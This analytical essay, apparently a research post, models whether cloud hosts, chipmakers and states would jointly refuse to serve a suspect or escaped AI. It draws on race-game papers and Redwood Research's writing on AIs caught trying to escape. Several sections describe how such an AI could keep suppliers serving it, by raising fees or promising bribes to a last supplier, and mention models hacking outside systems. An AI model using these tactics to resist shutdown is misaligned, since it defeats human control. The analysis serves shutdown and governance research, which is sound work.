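However high *c* is, a country gains nothing by holding back if its rival accelerates. One accelerating country imposes the full cost on both, so the other avoids none of it by holding back and gives up 16 in expected winnings. By the general formula for the confidence a party needs, each country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 16/*c*. That threshold is 80% when *c* is 20 and 50% when *c* is 32.

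The report's title makes a stronger claim than its findings support. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate *c*, and they conclude that the kind of game depends on whether governments believe the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. They expect the incentives to favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate that are based on a shared understanding of the risks.

### When the race has many rounds

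Governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also study a race with repeated rounds. As in other repeated games, the threat of later punishment can support cooperation, but here the game ends once AGI arrives. Until then, the countries receive returns from ordinary progress in AI.

Let *k* be the probability that a round passes without AGI, and let *r* be the extra interim return that a country gets in each round by holding back instead of accelerating, when its rival holds back. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, joint restraint is stable when:

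[(1 − *k*)/*k*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *r*

With the earlier numbers, *c* at 10, and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the left side is about 0.67. A race that would be a prisoner's dilemma if played once can therefore support restraint if holding back yields over 0.67 more per round. Interim returns can also undermine restraint. With *c* at 20, neither country would want to accelerate alone in a single round, but either would in the longer race if it gained an extra 0.5 per round by doing so.

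Threats can also help. Suppose both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, a country that breaks the agreement gains only a one-round head start. The head start is worth 16 if AGI arrives in that round, which has a 10% chance, so its expected value is 1.6. Breaking the agreement also leads to a loss of 10, so the country does better to keep it. But such agreements are weakest when AGI seems close, because if AGI had more than a 62.5% chance of arriving in the next round, the head start's expected value would exceed 10 and the threat would fail.

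act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post, is gloomier about time. Overfishing begins as a prisoner's dilemma, but it can turn into an assurance game as the fish run out and cheating brings in less. The post argues that AGI offers no such relief. A lead in AI doesn't wear out with use, the race may be decided only once, and rivals can't easily see how far ahead or how careless the leader is. It also concedes that the prize may be an illusion if racing makes a country likely to lose control of what it builds.

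### The inequality applied to refusal

Only some of Abraham and colleagues' quantities carry over to refusal, as they were not writing about suppliers. The difference *A* − *B* becomes the value of having the suspect AI's business rather than leaving it to someone else. The term *c* becomes the damage the AI does to the supplier itself, which may be a small part of the total. A cautious country might still win the race, but a host that refuses a customer doesn't get the fee, so *x* has no real counterpart and is zero.

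The outcome when both parties hold back is also different. In the race, one of the countries still builds AGI and collects *A*, so a country that holds back loses only its head start. When all the hosts refuse, nobody gets the AI's business and each is left with *B*.

With *A* at 100 and *B* at 20, a host gets 100 − *c* by serving alone and 20 from joint refusal, so serving alone is better until *c* reaches 80, compared with 16 in the race. If both hosts serve and split the business, each gets 60 − *c*, so they prefer joint refusal only when *c* is above 40.

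| Damage to each host (*c*) | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 40 | Deadlock |
| Between 40 and 80 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 80 | Assurance game |

The two hosting companies described at the start fit this pattern. The whole fee was 4 instead of 80, so the game changed when the damage reached 2 and again at 4, which is why damage of 1, 3 and 5 produced three different games.

So for a prize of a given size, the danger must be greater to sustain joint refusal than to sustain restraint in a race. Suppliers aren't necessarily harder to restrain than countries, since a hosting contract is worth far less than being first to AGI. But the need for greater danger does weaken one argument that refusal is an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at a payoff of 5 for joint restraint and 3 for racing alone, partly because they expect countries that cooperate to benefit in other ways. Hosts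 that jointly turn away a customer can expect fewer such benefits.

Deadlock is also a real possibility. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely. Over the whole race, the totals are 68 and 59, ignoring the risk of disaster. Joint safety becomes the better outcome only when players who always act unsafely have more than about a 13% chance of losing everything. Suppliers who think a suspect AI is only mildly dangerous could be in the same position, and would not want an agreement to refuse even if everyone kept to it.

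The lesson about repeated rounds depends on when the AI does its damage. If it attacks every month, like the agent in the Brown University case, hosts can see their losses grow and may find that joint refusal leaves them better off from month to month. The pessimists' case is strongest for a more patient AI, which might behave perfectly until it no longer needed its hosts. Until then, hosts would gain every month by serving it.

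### If a developer catches its AI trying to escape

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that a developer might keep deploying its AI even after catching it trying to escape. Refusal would then require suppliers to cut off an AI that its own developer was still willing to use.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* considered it plausible that developers would adopt a policy of no longer using a model after catching it trying to escape, though it acknowledged that this might seem an absurdly weak thing to ask of them. Shlegeris is more doubtful in Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, which deals with AIs that secretly work against their developers. He thinks companies are rather unlikely to simply withdraw such a model, even with strong evidence against it.

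A responsible company might have a good reason to keep using a model it knows to be scheming, if it decides that the model would help it greatly reduce the danger from other AIs. Shlegeris suspects that continuing to use the model, with much the same precautions, would add only one to five times the risk the company had already run before it discovered the scheming.

But he thinks this is only for desperate circumstances. He thinks the company should, at a minimum, disclose what it found and stop almost all use of that model and of any equally capable one. It should resume only if independent experts judge that this is the best way for the company to reduce risk. He guesses that companies that deploy known schemers won't be this careful.

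A host could persuade itself to serve in a similar way. It might believe that it watches its customers more closely than whichever company would take the AI next, so refusing would make the world less safe. Every host could believe this about itself. Suppliers might then keep serving even if they aren't greedy, and the optimists' point that a catastrophe would hurt suppliers too would not dissuade them.

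Later reports bear on the prediction only indirectly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees doubted whether their companies' strongest models could ever be safely released. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would sacrifice revenue, which counts against the idea that companies will sell anything they can build. But it would fall short of Shlegeris's minimum, which covers internal use, and the employees were describing fears rather than a confirmed escape attempt.

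People can also disagree about what an AI's behaviour means. After models hacked outside systems during tests in 2026, some commentators quoted in the forum post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* compared the behaviour to addiction and doubted that it revealed deeply misaligned goals. They may be right, but a developer that wanted to keep its model running would have strong reason to prefer that explanation, and so would the companies that sell it computing power.

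## The view that the game differs between suppliers, developers and states

Optimists and pessimists about joint refusal usually assume that every party has the same payoffs. Others think no single game describes the situation, because the parties have different fears and different things to gain. A chipmaker with plenty of other buyers might refuse to serve a suspect AI whatever anyone else did, while a government hoping to catch up with a rival might welcome the AI.

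Writers on AI already use different games to model different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The stronger claim here is that two parties to the same decision could be in different games. The model that shows this best is about two states racing to build superintelligence, so it too needs adapting before it applies to suppliers.

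### Four possible worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and six colleagues let each state either race or pause. Four quantities determine which is better:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, which falls on both states and is measured against a safe win, worth 1
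- technological uncertainty, σ

A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a winner that paused has no such risk. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure after consulting surveys of researchers, whose median forecast for human extinction is often around 5% but who give higher odds to catastrophes in general. A state that pauses can still finish first, so the word "pause" is slightly misleading. The state gives up some speed for safety, and a rival that races against it gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability.

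When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With σ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, that comes to 88%. If the winner takes everything, the formulas in the appendix then give the following ranges for *C*.

| World | What the states do | Evenly matched states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
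| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Trust is an assurance game. Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma when the states are evenly matched, but it has elements of both games when one state is well ahead. In that case, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too.

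Greater fear of losing control moves a pair of states out of Preemption, and where they go next depends on the gap between them. Evenly matched states enter Trust. In this example, a pair enters Subversion only if the leader's chance of winning at equal effort is above about 79%. A smaller prize also helps states leave Preemption. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, evenly matched states leave when *C* reaches 0.8.

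Doubling σ has about the same effect. One of the two states always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, so σ measures how far luck decides the winner. The more luck matters, the less extra speed is worth. They interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that such doubt encourages restraint, but that doesn't follow from formulas in which someone always wins.

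Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of AI is making a moratorium more plausible, but that the room for one "currently appears limited". In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they add that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. This concession is notable because two of the group, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Their evidence that fear is growing is less convincing, because most of it dates from 2023 and 2024 and some of it is the institute's own open letter and polling.

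The model also uses the same *W* for both states, though they may not want the same thing. A commenter under the essay says the race is mostly an American idea and China cares more about spreading cheap models and using AI in industry. If that is right, the two governments could face the same danger and still be in different games.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.2, as before, and that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The formulas give these payoffs, with the leader's first.

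| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whether the laggard pauses or races. If the laggard races, a leader that pauses still has a 62% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. Racing too would raise that chance to 88%, but it would also raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%. The laggard does better by racing in either case, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In the terms used for suppliers, the leader is in a Harmony game and the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma.

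The leader's caution weakens its bargaining position. If *C* were 1 instead of 2, the leader would copy the laggard. A laggard that visibly paused first could then expect the leader to pause too, and would get 0.12 instead of the −0.05 it gets when both race. When *C* is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard gains nothing by pausing first.

*Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, a forum post, argues in general terms that the laggard should pause first. A state that is certain to lose might as well lose to a rival that has time to be careful. The argument requires strict conditions: the laggard can't catch up, the leader won't slow down enough to be overtaken, second place has no prize worth racing for, and the laggard would rather live under the leader than see an AI take over. The leader should then pause too, if it can tell when the laggard resumes and is sure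 of staying ahead. By the post's own account, a laggard not far behind might catch up with some luck. In Roussel and colleagues' example, a 38% chance of winning is ample reason to try.

A little evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. The researchers found this pattern only after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, so it needs confirming.

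AI developers could end up in a similar position for purely commercial reasons. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower races at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits. This is less alarming than Subversion because the danger in their model comes only from the most advanced AI. The follower therefore adds no danger until it catches up, and both firms may then hold back. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower may overtake a careful leader and then lose control.

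Applied to refusal, Subversion describes a leading state that cuts off a suspect AI and a lagging state that takes it in. The lagging state would gain a capable system its rival had given up, and the danger to everyone would depend on how well the lagging state could control it.

### Sabotage and shared risk

States, unlike hosting companies, can also attack the other side's machines. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the United States and China competing to build AGI. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. They would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other.

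Root then adds complications one at a time. The prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and, more surprisingly, repeated play each make the rivalry more dangerous. In Skyrms's example, the prospect of meeting again turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but Root's result suggests that governments should not rely on this effect. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. The two countries might then support an agreement against proliferation.

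Root and Roussel's team therefore agree that a shared danger makes restraint possible. Neither considers a state deciding whether to let a suspect AI keep running. The threat of sabotage could make serving alone less attractive, because a state that sheltered the AI after everyone else had refused would risk an attack on its data centres. But a government that expected an attack would also have good reason to hide the AI.

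### How five parties might rank the outcomes

The rankings below are reasoned illustrations, not findings. They treat all the other suppliers as one party, except that for each of the two states the other party is its rival. They also assume that the AI is dangerous enough to worry everyone but not so dangerous that serving it looks suicidal. As before, T is serving alone, R is joint refusal, P is joint service and S is refusing alone.

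| Party | Ranking, best first | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant chipmaker | R, S, P, T | Harmony |
| Cloud firm with a stake in the developer | T, P, S, R | Deadlock |
| Small cloud firm short of customers | T, R, P, S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Leading state | R, T, P, S | Assurance game |
| Lagging state | T, R, P, S | Prisoner's dilemma |

**The dominant chipmaker** has little to lose by refusing. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so a customer spending $1 billion a quarter would account for less than 1% of that revenue. If demand is strong, the chipmaker can sell the same chips to somebody else. Joint refusal is its best outcome because that also removes the danger from the AI. Serving alone is its worst because the chipmaker would take all the blame for a sale it didn't need. The ranking would change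 if the suspect AI belonged to one of its biggest customers. The largest cloud firms accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Few chipmakers would want to be the only one to offend such a large buyer, so an assurance game would describe this case better.

**A cloud firm with a stake in the developer** earns fees from the AI and also owns part of its value. It gains most by serving alone, and joint service still protects its investment. Refusing alone loses the fees, but its shares hold their value if other hosts keep the AI running. Joint refusal is the worst outcome because it threatens the shares as well. Such a firm might therefore refuse publicly while hoping that other hosts don't. This preference could be weaker if the developer has other products, since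 shutting down one model needn't then destroy the stake, or if the AI could cause a disaster, which might well destroy it.

**The small cloud firm** may need the contract to survive. If it is the only host, it gets all the AI's business. If everyone serves, larger rivals take most of the fees and the AI keeps attacking people, so the firm would prefer joint refusal. Refusing alone is its worst outcome, because it faces the attacks and earns no fees. It can also expect the AI's operator to approach it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes suspending a customer's account as easy for cloud firms, but notes that the customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country. A firm close to bankruptcy might not care about the attacks, and would then be in Deadlock.

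**The leading state** already has strong AI of its own. A suspect system would add only a little to its lead and might do its worst damage at home, so the leader prefers joint refusal. But if the lagging state is going to use the AI, the leader would rather use it too than let its lead shrink, which makes this an assurance game. A leader as worried as the one in Subversion would refuse whatever the lagging state did, which would make it a Harmony game.

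**The lagging state** sees an AI that others have rejected as a chance to catch up, so its best outcome is to serve alone. It prefers joint refusal to joint service, which would keep it behind and leave the danger in place. Refusing alone is worst, because the leader gets the benefit and everyone shares the danger. If the state had no realistic hope of catching up, the argument for pausing from behind would apply, and it might be willing to refuse once it was sure the leader would too.

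Changing one assumption behind these rankings moves almost every party into another game, so anyone who chooses the assumptions after seeing what the parties do can explain any behaviour. The approach is useful only if people state the rankings before a crisis and then compare them with how the parties act. It does at least draw attention to the parties most likely to hold out, which an average over all suppliers would hide.

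### Whether one unwilling party is enough

If the two hosting companies' fees stay the same as before but the agent's attacks cost A 5 and B only 3, then A is in an assurance game and B is in a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A serves** | −1, −3 | −3, −1 |

B serves regardless of what A does. A knows this, so A serves too, and joint refusal fails although both companies would prefer it. If A were in a Harmony game, it would refuse and leave B as the only host. One party in a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock is therefore enough to prevent a unanimous refusal, and it can lead others to serve even though they were willing to refuse.

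The AI might still stop even if a small host wants to serve it, because the host also needs chips, electricity and a network connection. The outcome depends on how many suppliers the AI needs and whether the willing ones can manage without the one that refuses.

It may also be cheaper to change one party's incentives than everyone's. A fine of between 1 and 2 that applied only to B would put both companies in an assurance game. A could also pay B to refuse. Any payment between 2 and 3 would make refusal B's best choice whatever A did, and would leave A better off than if both served. But payments would give every supplier a reason to pretend to be unwilling to refuse. A firm in Deadlock would also cost more to win over, because somebody would have to compensate it for the lost value of its stake.

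Two parties in a prisoner's dilemma can still keep an agreement if cheating is likely enough to be caught in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows this for two countries that have paused AI development. In the example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody responds, and 1 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the temptation to cheat. Each country must also gain more from the pause than it spends on monitoring, and it remains an equilibrium for both to race. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that could enforce an international agreement, reaches a similar result. States would keep to the agreement if a cheat had at most a 75% chance of winning, if uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe,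 and if winning were no more than about 1.5 times as good as the agreement.

By the same reasoning, B would need to face at least a 50% chance that A would find out and start serving the agent again. The threat is credible, since A loses less by serving than by refusing alone. But it is a strange way to protect the public, because A would punish B by helping to run the AI they had both agreed to stop.

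A joint refusal can also fail when everyone is willing to take part. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two AI firms. Each would stop if the other did, but can't rule out that the other will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. If it is high, two willing firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because with moderate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Hosts that could quickly check on one another might likewise each wait for another to refuse first.

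## Whether one supplier's refusal changes the outcome: a worked model

Five identical companies, all equally afraid of the same AI, could face a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or Deadlock. Which game they face depends on how much one company's refusal reduces the danger and how much the AI pays the companies that keep serving it.

### How refusing differs from racing

The war, loss of control and domestic coup that Katzke and Futerman fear from a race would all follow from a state's own project, so a state that abandons its project removes that source of danger. A host that turns away a suspect AI withdraws only its own machines, and the AI, which already exists, may carry on elsewhere.

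An AI that already exists can also raise its offer each time a supplier refuses, whereas nobody in a race can raise the prize to tempt a hesitant competitor.

Refusal is also likely to involve more parties than the two players in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which assumes only two on the grounds that superintelligence requires an immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. Running an already trained model takes far less of both, so many companies could do it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic scenario, in which a rogue AI has spread to a few easily found data centres, and a pessimistic one, in which copies run on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines. The owners of hijacked machines don't know they are serving the AI, so they can't decide to refuse.

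Some race models do have many players. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed. The risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five if no team knows how capable anyone is, differences in skill matter about as much as differences in caution, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. More teams can instead lower the risk if each team knows its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because a larger field is more likely to include a team that can win without giving up safety.

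One remaining supplier may be enough to keep a suspect AI running. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one builder is also enough to cause a disaster, but each side has only one rival to worry about. If twenty companies could host an AI, each would have to worry about nineteen others.

### Case 1: every refusal helps a little

This model uses invented numbers. Five suppliers each earn 30, after expenses, by serving the AI. Each believes it has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 if the AI keeps running at full strength, which is an expected loss of 100. The model assumes they agree about the danger, although real suppliers would probably dispute the evidence.

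Suppose first that the AI does more damage the more computing power it has, and that no supplier has room to take over another's share. Each refusal then cuts the danger by a fifth. The table shows one supplier's expected payoff.

| Number of others refusing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It serves** | −70 | −50 | −30 | −10 | 10 |
| **It refuses** | −80 | −60 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

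Whatever the others do, a supplier that refuses reduces its expected loss by 20 but gives up its fee of 30. All five therefore serve and each ends up at −70, when each would have had 0 if all had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each supplier controls only a fifth of the danger, even though its expected loss when all serve is more than three times its fee.

With three suppliers, each refusal would reduce the refuser's own harm by 33, and all three would refuse without any agreement. With twenty, it would reduce that harm by only 5. *The Tragedy of Productivity* explained that large groups find cooperation hard because a fixed total harm is divided among more parties. In this model, each supplier bears the full harm of 100 however many suppliers there are, but each refusal prevents less of it as their number grows.

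*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) analyses choices like this one when many people face them. It begins with hockey players who went without helmets because the others did. One had told Newsweek that they would all wear helmets, and nobody would mind, if the league made them. Schelling also mentions boycotts, another kind of joint refusal. For most of the article he assumes, as this model does, that everyone has the same payoffs and that only the number of people making each choice matters.

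Schelling describes a prisoner's dilemma with many players by finding the smallest group that would gain by cooperating even if nobody else did. In this model, that group is two suppliers. If two refuse, they may resent the three free riders that keep serving and get −30, but they still get −60 each instead of the −70 they would each get if everyone served.

The pair must be able to bind its members, because either would gain another 10 by going back to serving. If a common owner or an enforceable contract makes them act as one, refusing together saves each of them 40 and loses each 30, so it is their best choice whatever anyone else does. The same is true of a bloc of three. If the five suppliers formed a pair and a trio, both blocs would refuse and the dilemma would disappear. Schelling finds that a prisoner's dilemma among individuals can become any of four games when two equal blocs play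 it, only one of which is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Case 2: only complete refusal stops the AI

Suppose instead that any one supplier has enough capacity to run the whole AI. The AI then stops only if all five suppliers refuse. A supplier is *pivotal* if its refusal decides whether the AI stops, which here requires the other four to refuse as well. The next table gives one supplier's payoffs at the usual fee of 30 and at the higher fees discussed below.

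| | At least one other serves | All four others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **It refuses** | −100 | 0 |
| **It serves, and the fee is always 30** | −70 | −70 |
| **It serves, and the fee is 120 for a sole supplier, otherwise 30** | −70 | 20 |
| **It serves, and the fee is always 120** | 20 | 20 |

When the fee is always 30, a supplier does better by refusing if all the others refuse, and by serving if at least one other serves. This is an assurance game. A joint refusal needs no enforcement, because a supplier that broke it would reduce its own payoff from 0 to −70.

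The suppliers might still fail to achieve joint refusal. Refusing is the better bet only if a supplier thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all four others will refuse. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 74% likely to refuse, since 0.74 to the fourth power is about 0.3. This requirement rises quickly with the number of suppliers.

| Number of suppliers | How likely each other supplier must be to refuse |
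|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 94% |

Suppose a supplier thinks each of the others is 90% likely to refuse. With five suppliers, there is a 66% chance that the other four all refuse, so the supplier should refuse too. With twenty, the chance that the other nineteen all refuse is only 14%, so the supplier should keep serving.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that suppliers decide independently. If each of the twenty instead thinks a government warning is 50% likely to persuade all of them and 50% likely to persuade none, each should refuse, however many suppliers there are. A public signal that everyone expects everyone else to follow could therefore do more to bring about a joint refusal than a series of private assurances.

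It would also help if suppliers decided one at a time, in public, and knew one another's payoffs. The fifth would refuse if the first four had. Knowing this, the fourth would refuse if the first three had, and so on back to the first, which could refuse without much fear. Schelling warns that people can get stuck waiting for one another to move. But he thinks communication may be enough to prevent this when a choice is made only once, because nobody has a reason to choose wrongly after everyone recognises the right choice.

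If one supplier, such as a host in another country, would serve the AI no matter what, the remaining four would get −100 each by refusing together and −70 each by serving together, so they would be in Deadlock. Schelling describes a similar effect of group size. In one of his examples, a group has two equilibria, a smaller group with the same payoffs is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a still smaller one has no worthwhile coalition.

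### If some of the suppliers are enough

A joint refusal might not have to be unanimous. Suppose three refusals would leave the AI too weak to do harm, though still able to pay the other two suppliers. A supplier would then gain from refusing only if it expected exactly two others to refuse, because its refusal would achieve nothing if fewer did and would be unnecessary if more did.

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) calls these threshold games. Trust can be harmful in them. If a supplier thinks each of the others is 50% likely to refuse, it has a 37.5% chance of being pivotal, and it should refuse. If it thinks each is 90% likely to refuse, the chance falls to about 5%, and it should serve. Askell and colleagues note that more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate in anti-coordination games, where each party does best by doing the opposite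 of the other.

Schelling's example is a committee meeting. Going is pointless if there will be no quorum, and unnecessary if there will be one anyway. Suppliers in this position would probably argue about which three should give up their fees, and might need to compensate those three or take turns.

### Case 3: the last supplier earns more

Now suppose the AI that needs only one supplier pays 120 to a supplier that serves it alone, but still pays 30 to each if more than one serves. A supplier whose four competitors all refuse now gets 20 by serving and 0 by refusing. If any competitor serves, the supplier still does better by serving too. Serving is therefore always best, so all five serve and end up at −70 again.

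The AI needs no extra money to do this. It already pays 150 in total when all five serve, so it could pay the 120 out of what it saves as the others leave. Because all five keep serving, it never has to pay the 120.

Dal Bó (2000) studies this trick in voting in *Bribing Voters*. A property developer wants to buy a green space from three neighbours at a very low price and build on it. The sale needs two votes, and all three neighbours would lose by it. The developer promises each neighbour slightly more than that loss, but only if that neighbour and exactly one other vote yes. A neighbour whose vote is decisive gains by voting yes, and one whose vote isn't decisive loses nothing by it. So all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the developer gets the land without paying any bribes.

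For hosting, this means a suspect AI might only have to cover its suppliers' expenses. If it promised over 100 to any supplier left serving alone, serving would never be worse than refusing, and would be better if everyone else refused. All five would then keep a dangerous AI running for no profit. In practice they might refuse, since they would gain so little if any of the others served.

Dal Bó assumes that the briber can be relied on to pay, and finds that the scheme may work less well if voters doubt this. Suppliers might have the same doubt about an escaped AI. But Dal Bó also finds that a briber can save money if voters overestimate its wealth. Rumours of stolen cryptocurrency might be enough to make suppliers worry about what the AI could offer their competitors.

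A non-binding agreement among the voters doesn't weaken the briber's influence, but a binding one does. The same goes for the five suppliers. If they merely promised one another to refuse, any of them could gain 20 by serving while the others refused. Deciding in turn wouldn't help either, because the fifth supplier would serve, and the others would know it.

Suppliers could sign a contract that took effect only if all five signed. Signing would be safe, because a supplier would keep earning its fee if anyone held out. The model in *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) has a similar safeguard. People who pay towards a public good get their money back if the total falls short of a minimum, and signing a contract before the game is a dominant strategy. For the five suppliers, signing can only help, since it leads either to −70, which they would have got anyway, or to 0. But someone would have to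 be able to enforce the contract against a supplier that had just been offered 120.

Forming blocs would help here too. If one owner held two suppliers, serving alone would earn it 120 but expose its two companies to an expected loss of 200. Two blocs, a pair and a trio, would therefore be in an assurance game, whereas a single supplier acting for itself would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even a smaller premium makes cooperation harder. If a sole supplier earned 90 instead of 120, the game would still be an assurance game, since serving alone would bring −10. But each supplier would need to be more than 75% sure that all four others would refuse, or about 93% sure of each one.

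### Case 4: everyone earns more

If the AI pays 120 to every supplier, even when all five serve, each gets 20 from joint service and 0 from joint refusal. The game is then Deadlock, and the suppliers serve because they consider the money worth the risk.

The model leaves out other people's losses, and those people may not agree. Schelling points out that it isn't always good for outsiders when a group manages to organise itself, as when conspirators form a monopoly, though these five suppliers don't even need to conspire.

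A fine of 25 for serving the AI would turn both this case and the previous one into assurance games, because a sole supplier would then get −5. If only a sole supplier earns 120, each supplier should refuse when it thinks there is more than an even chance that all the others will. But if everyone earns 120, it needs to be 95% sure, because refusing in vain means giving up a much larger fee. A fine just high enough to change the game might therefore not change what the suppliers do.

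### What the two camps disagree about

In all four cases, each supplier fears an expected loss of 100, yet the cases produce three different games. Raising that loss also affects the cases differently, and the table shows which game the suppliers would be in at other levels.

| Case | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every refusal helps a little** | Below 30 | 30 to 150 | Harmony |
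| **Only complete refusal works, and the fee is always 30** | Below 30 | Never | Assurance game |
| **Only complete refusal works, and a sole supplier earns 120** | Below 30 | 30 to 120 | Assurance game |
| **Only complete refusal works, and everyone earns 120** | Below 120 | Never | Assurance game |

The optimists are right that enough fear ends the prisoner's dilemma, but the fact that everyone would suffer doesn't make it an assurance game. When every refusal helps a little, no level of fear produces an assurance game. As fear rises, the suppliers go straight from a prisoner's dilemma to refusing of their own accord.

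An optimist about joint refusal has to deny that serving the AI is always a supplier's best choice. Denying that the suppliers would all gain from joint refusal gives no reason for optimism, because it means they would rather keep the AI running.

If one supplier can keep the AI going, serving is always best only if the last supplier's fee exceeds that supplier's own expected loss. With a fee of 120, raising the chance of a loss of 1,000 from 10% to 13% turns the dilemma into an assurance game, so optimists and pessimists could disagree about which game it is while agreeing about nearly everything else. Nobody can estimate the risk from a suspect AI that precisely, so near the boundary there may be no way to tell which game the suppliers are in.

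The camps also need to settle how much one refusal achieves when others continue to serve, which depends partly on how much hardware the AI needs. An AI that fits on one company's spare machines needs only one willing host, while an AI that needs most of the world's best chips would lose capacity with every refusal. The pessimists' argument about the last supplier's fee applies mainly to the smaller AI. Their argument about diluted control applies to the larger one, but it weakens if only two or three companies can supply it.

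Suppliers who agreed that refusal was an assurance game could still disagree about whether it would succeed. Success depends on how many suppliers the AI could turn to and whether they would act on the same signal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that cloud companies should verify their customers' identities, so that a rogue AI can't easily rent new machines. In this model, such checks would help by reducing the number of suppliers that have to trust one another. If the checks left five possible hosts instead of twenty, the confidence each supplier needed in each of the others would fall from 94% to 74%.

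## How sure suppliers must be that the AI is dangerous

In the worked model, all five suppliers thought there was a 10% chance the AI was dangerous, and each knew the others agreed. Suppliers of a real suspect AI would probably have seen different evidence, or drawn different conclusions from the same evidence, and even small differences could stop them from refusing together.

Here the AI stops only if all five suppliers refuse, and the fee is still 30 and the possible loss 1,000. A supplier that is certain the other four will refuse should join them if it puts the chance of danger above 3%, because a 3% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 30, the same as the fee. If the suppliers' estimates differ slightly and none of them knows whose is lowest, the chance of danger has to be at least 15% for them to refuse.

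### Slightly different readings of the same evidence

The higher figure comes from the theory of *global games*, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. The idea goes back to van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993).

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give the example of two people deciding whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while staying out pays nothing. If both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, this is an assurance game, and they might both invest or both stay out.

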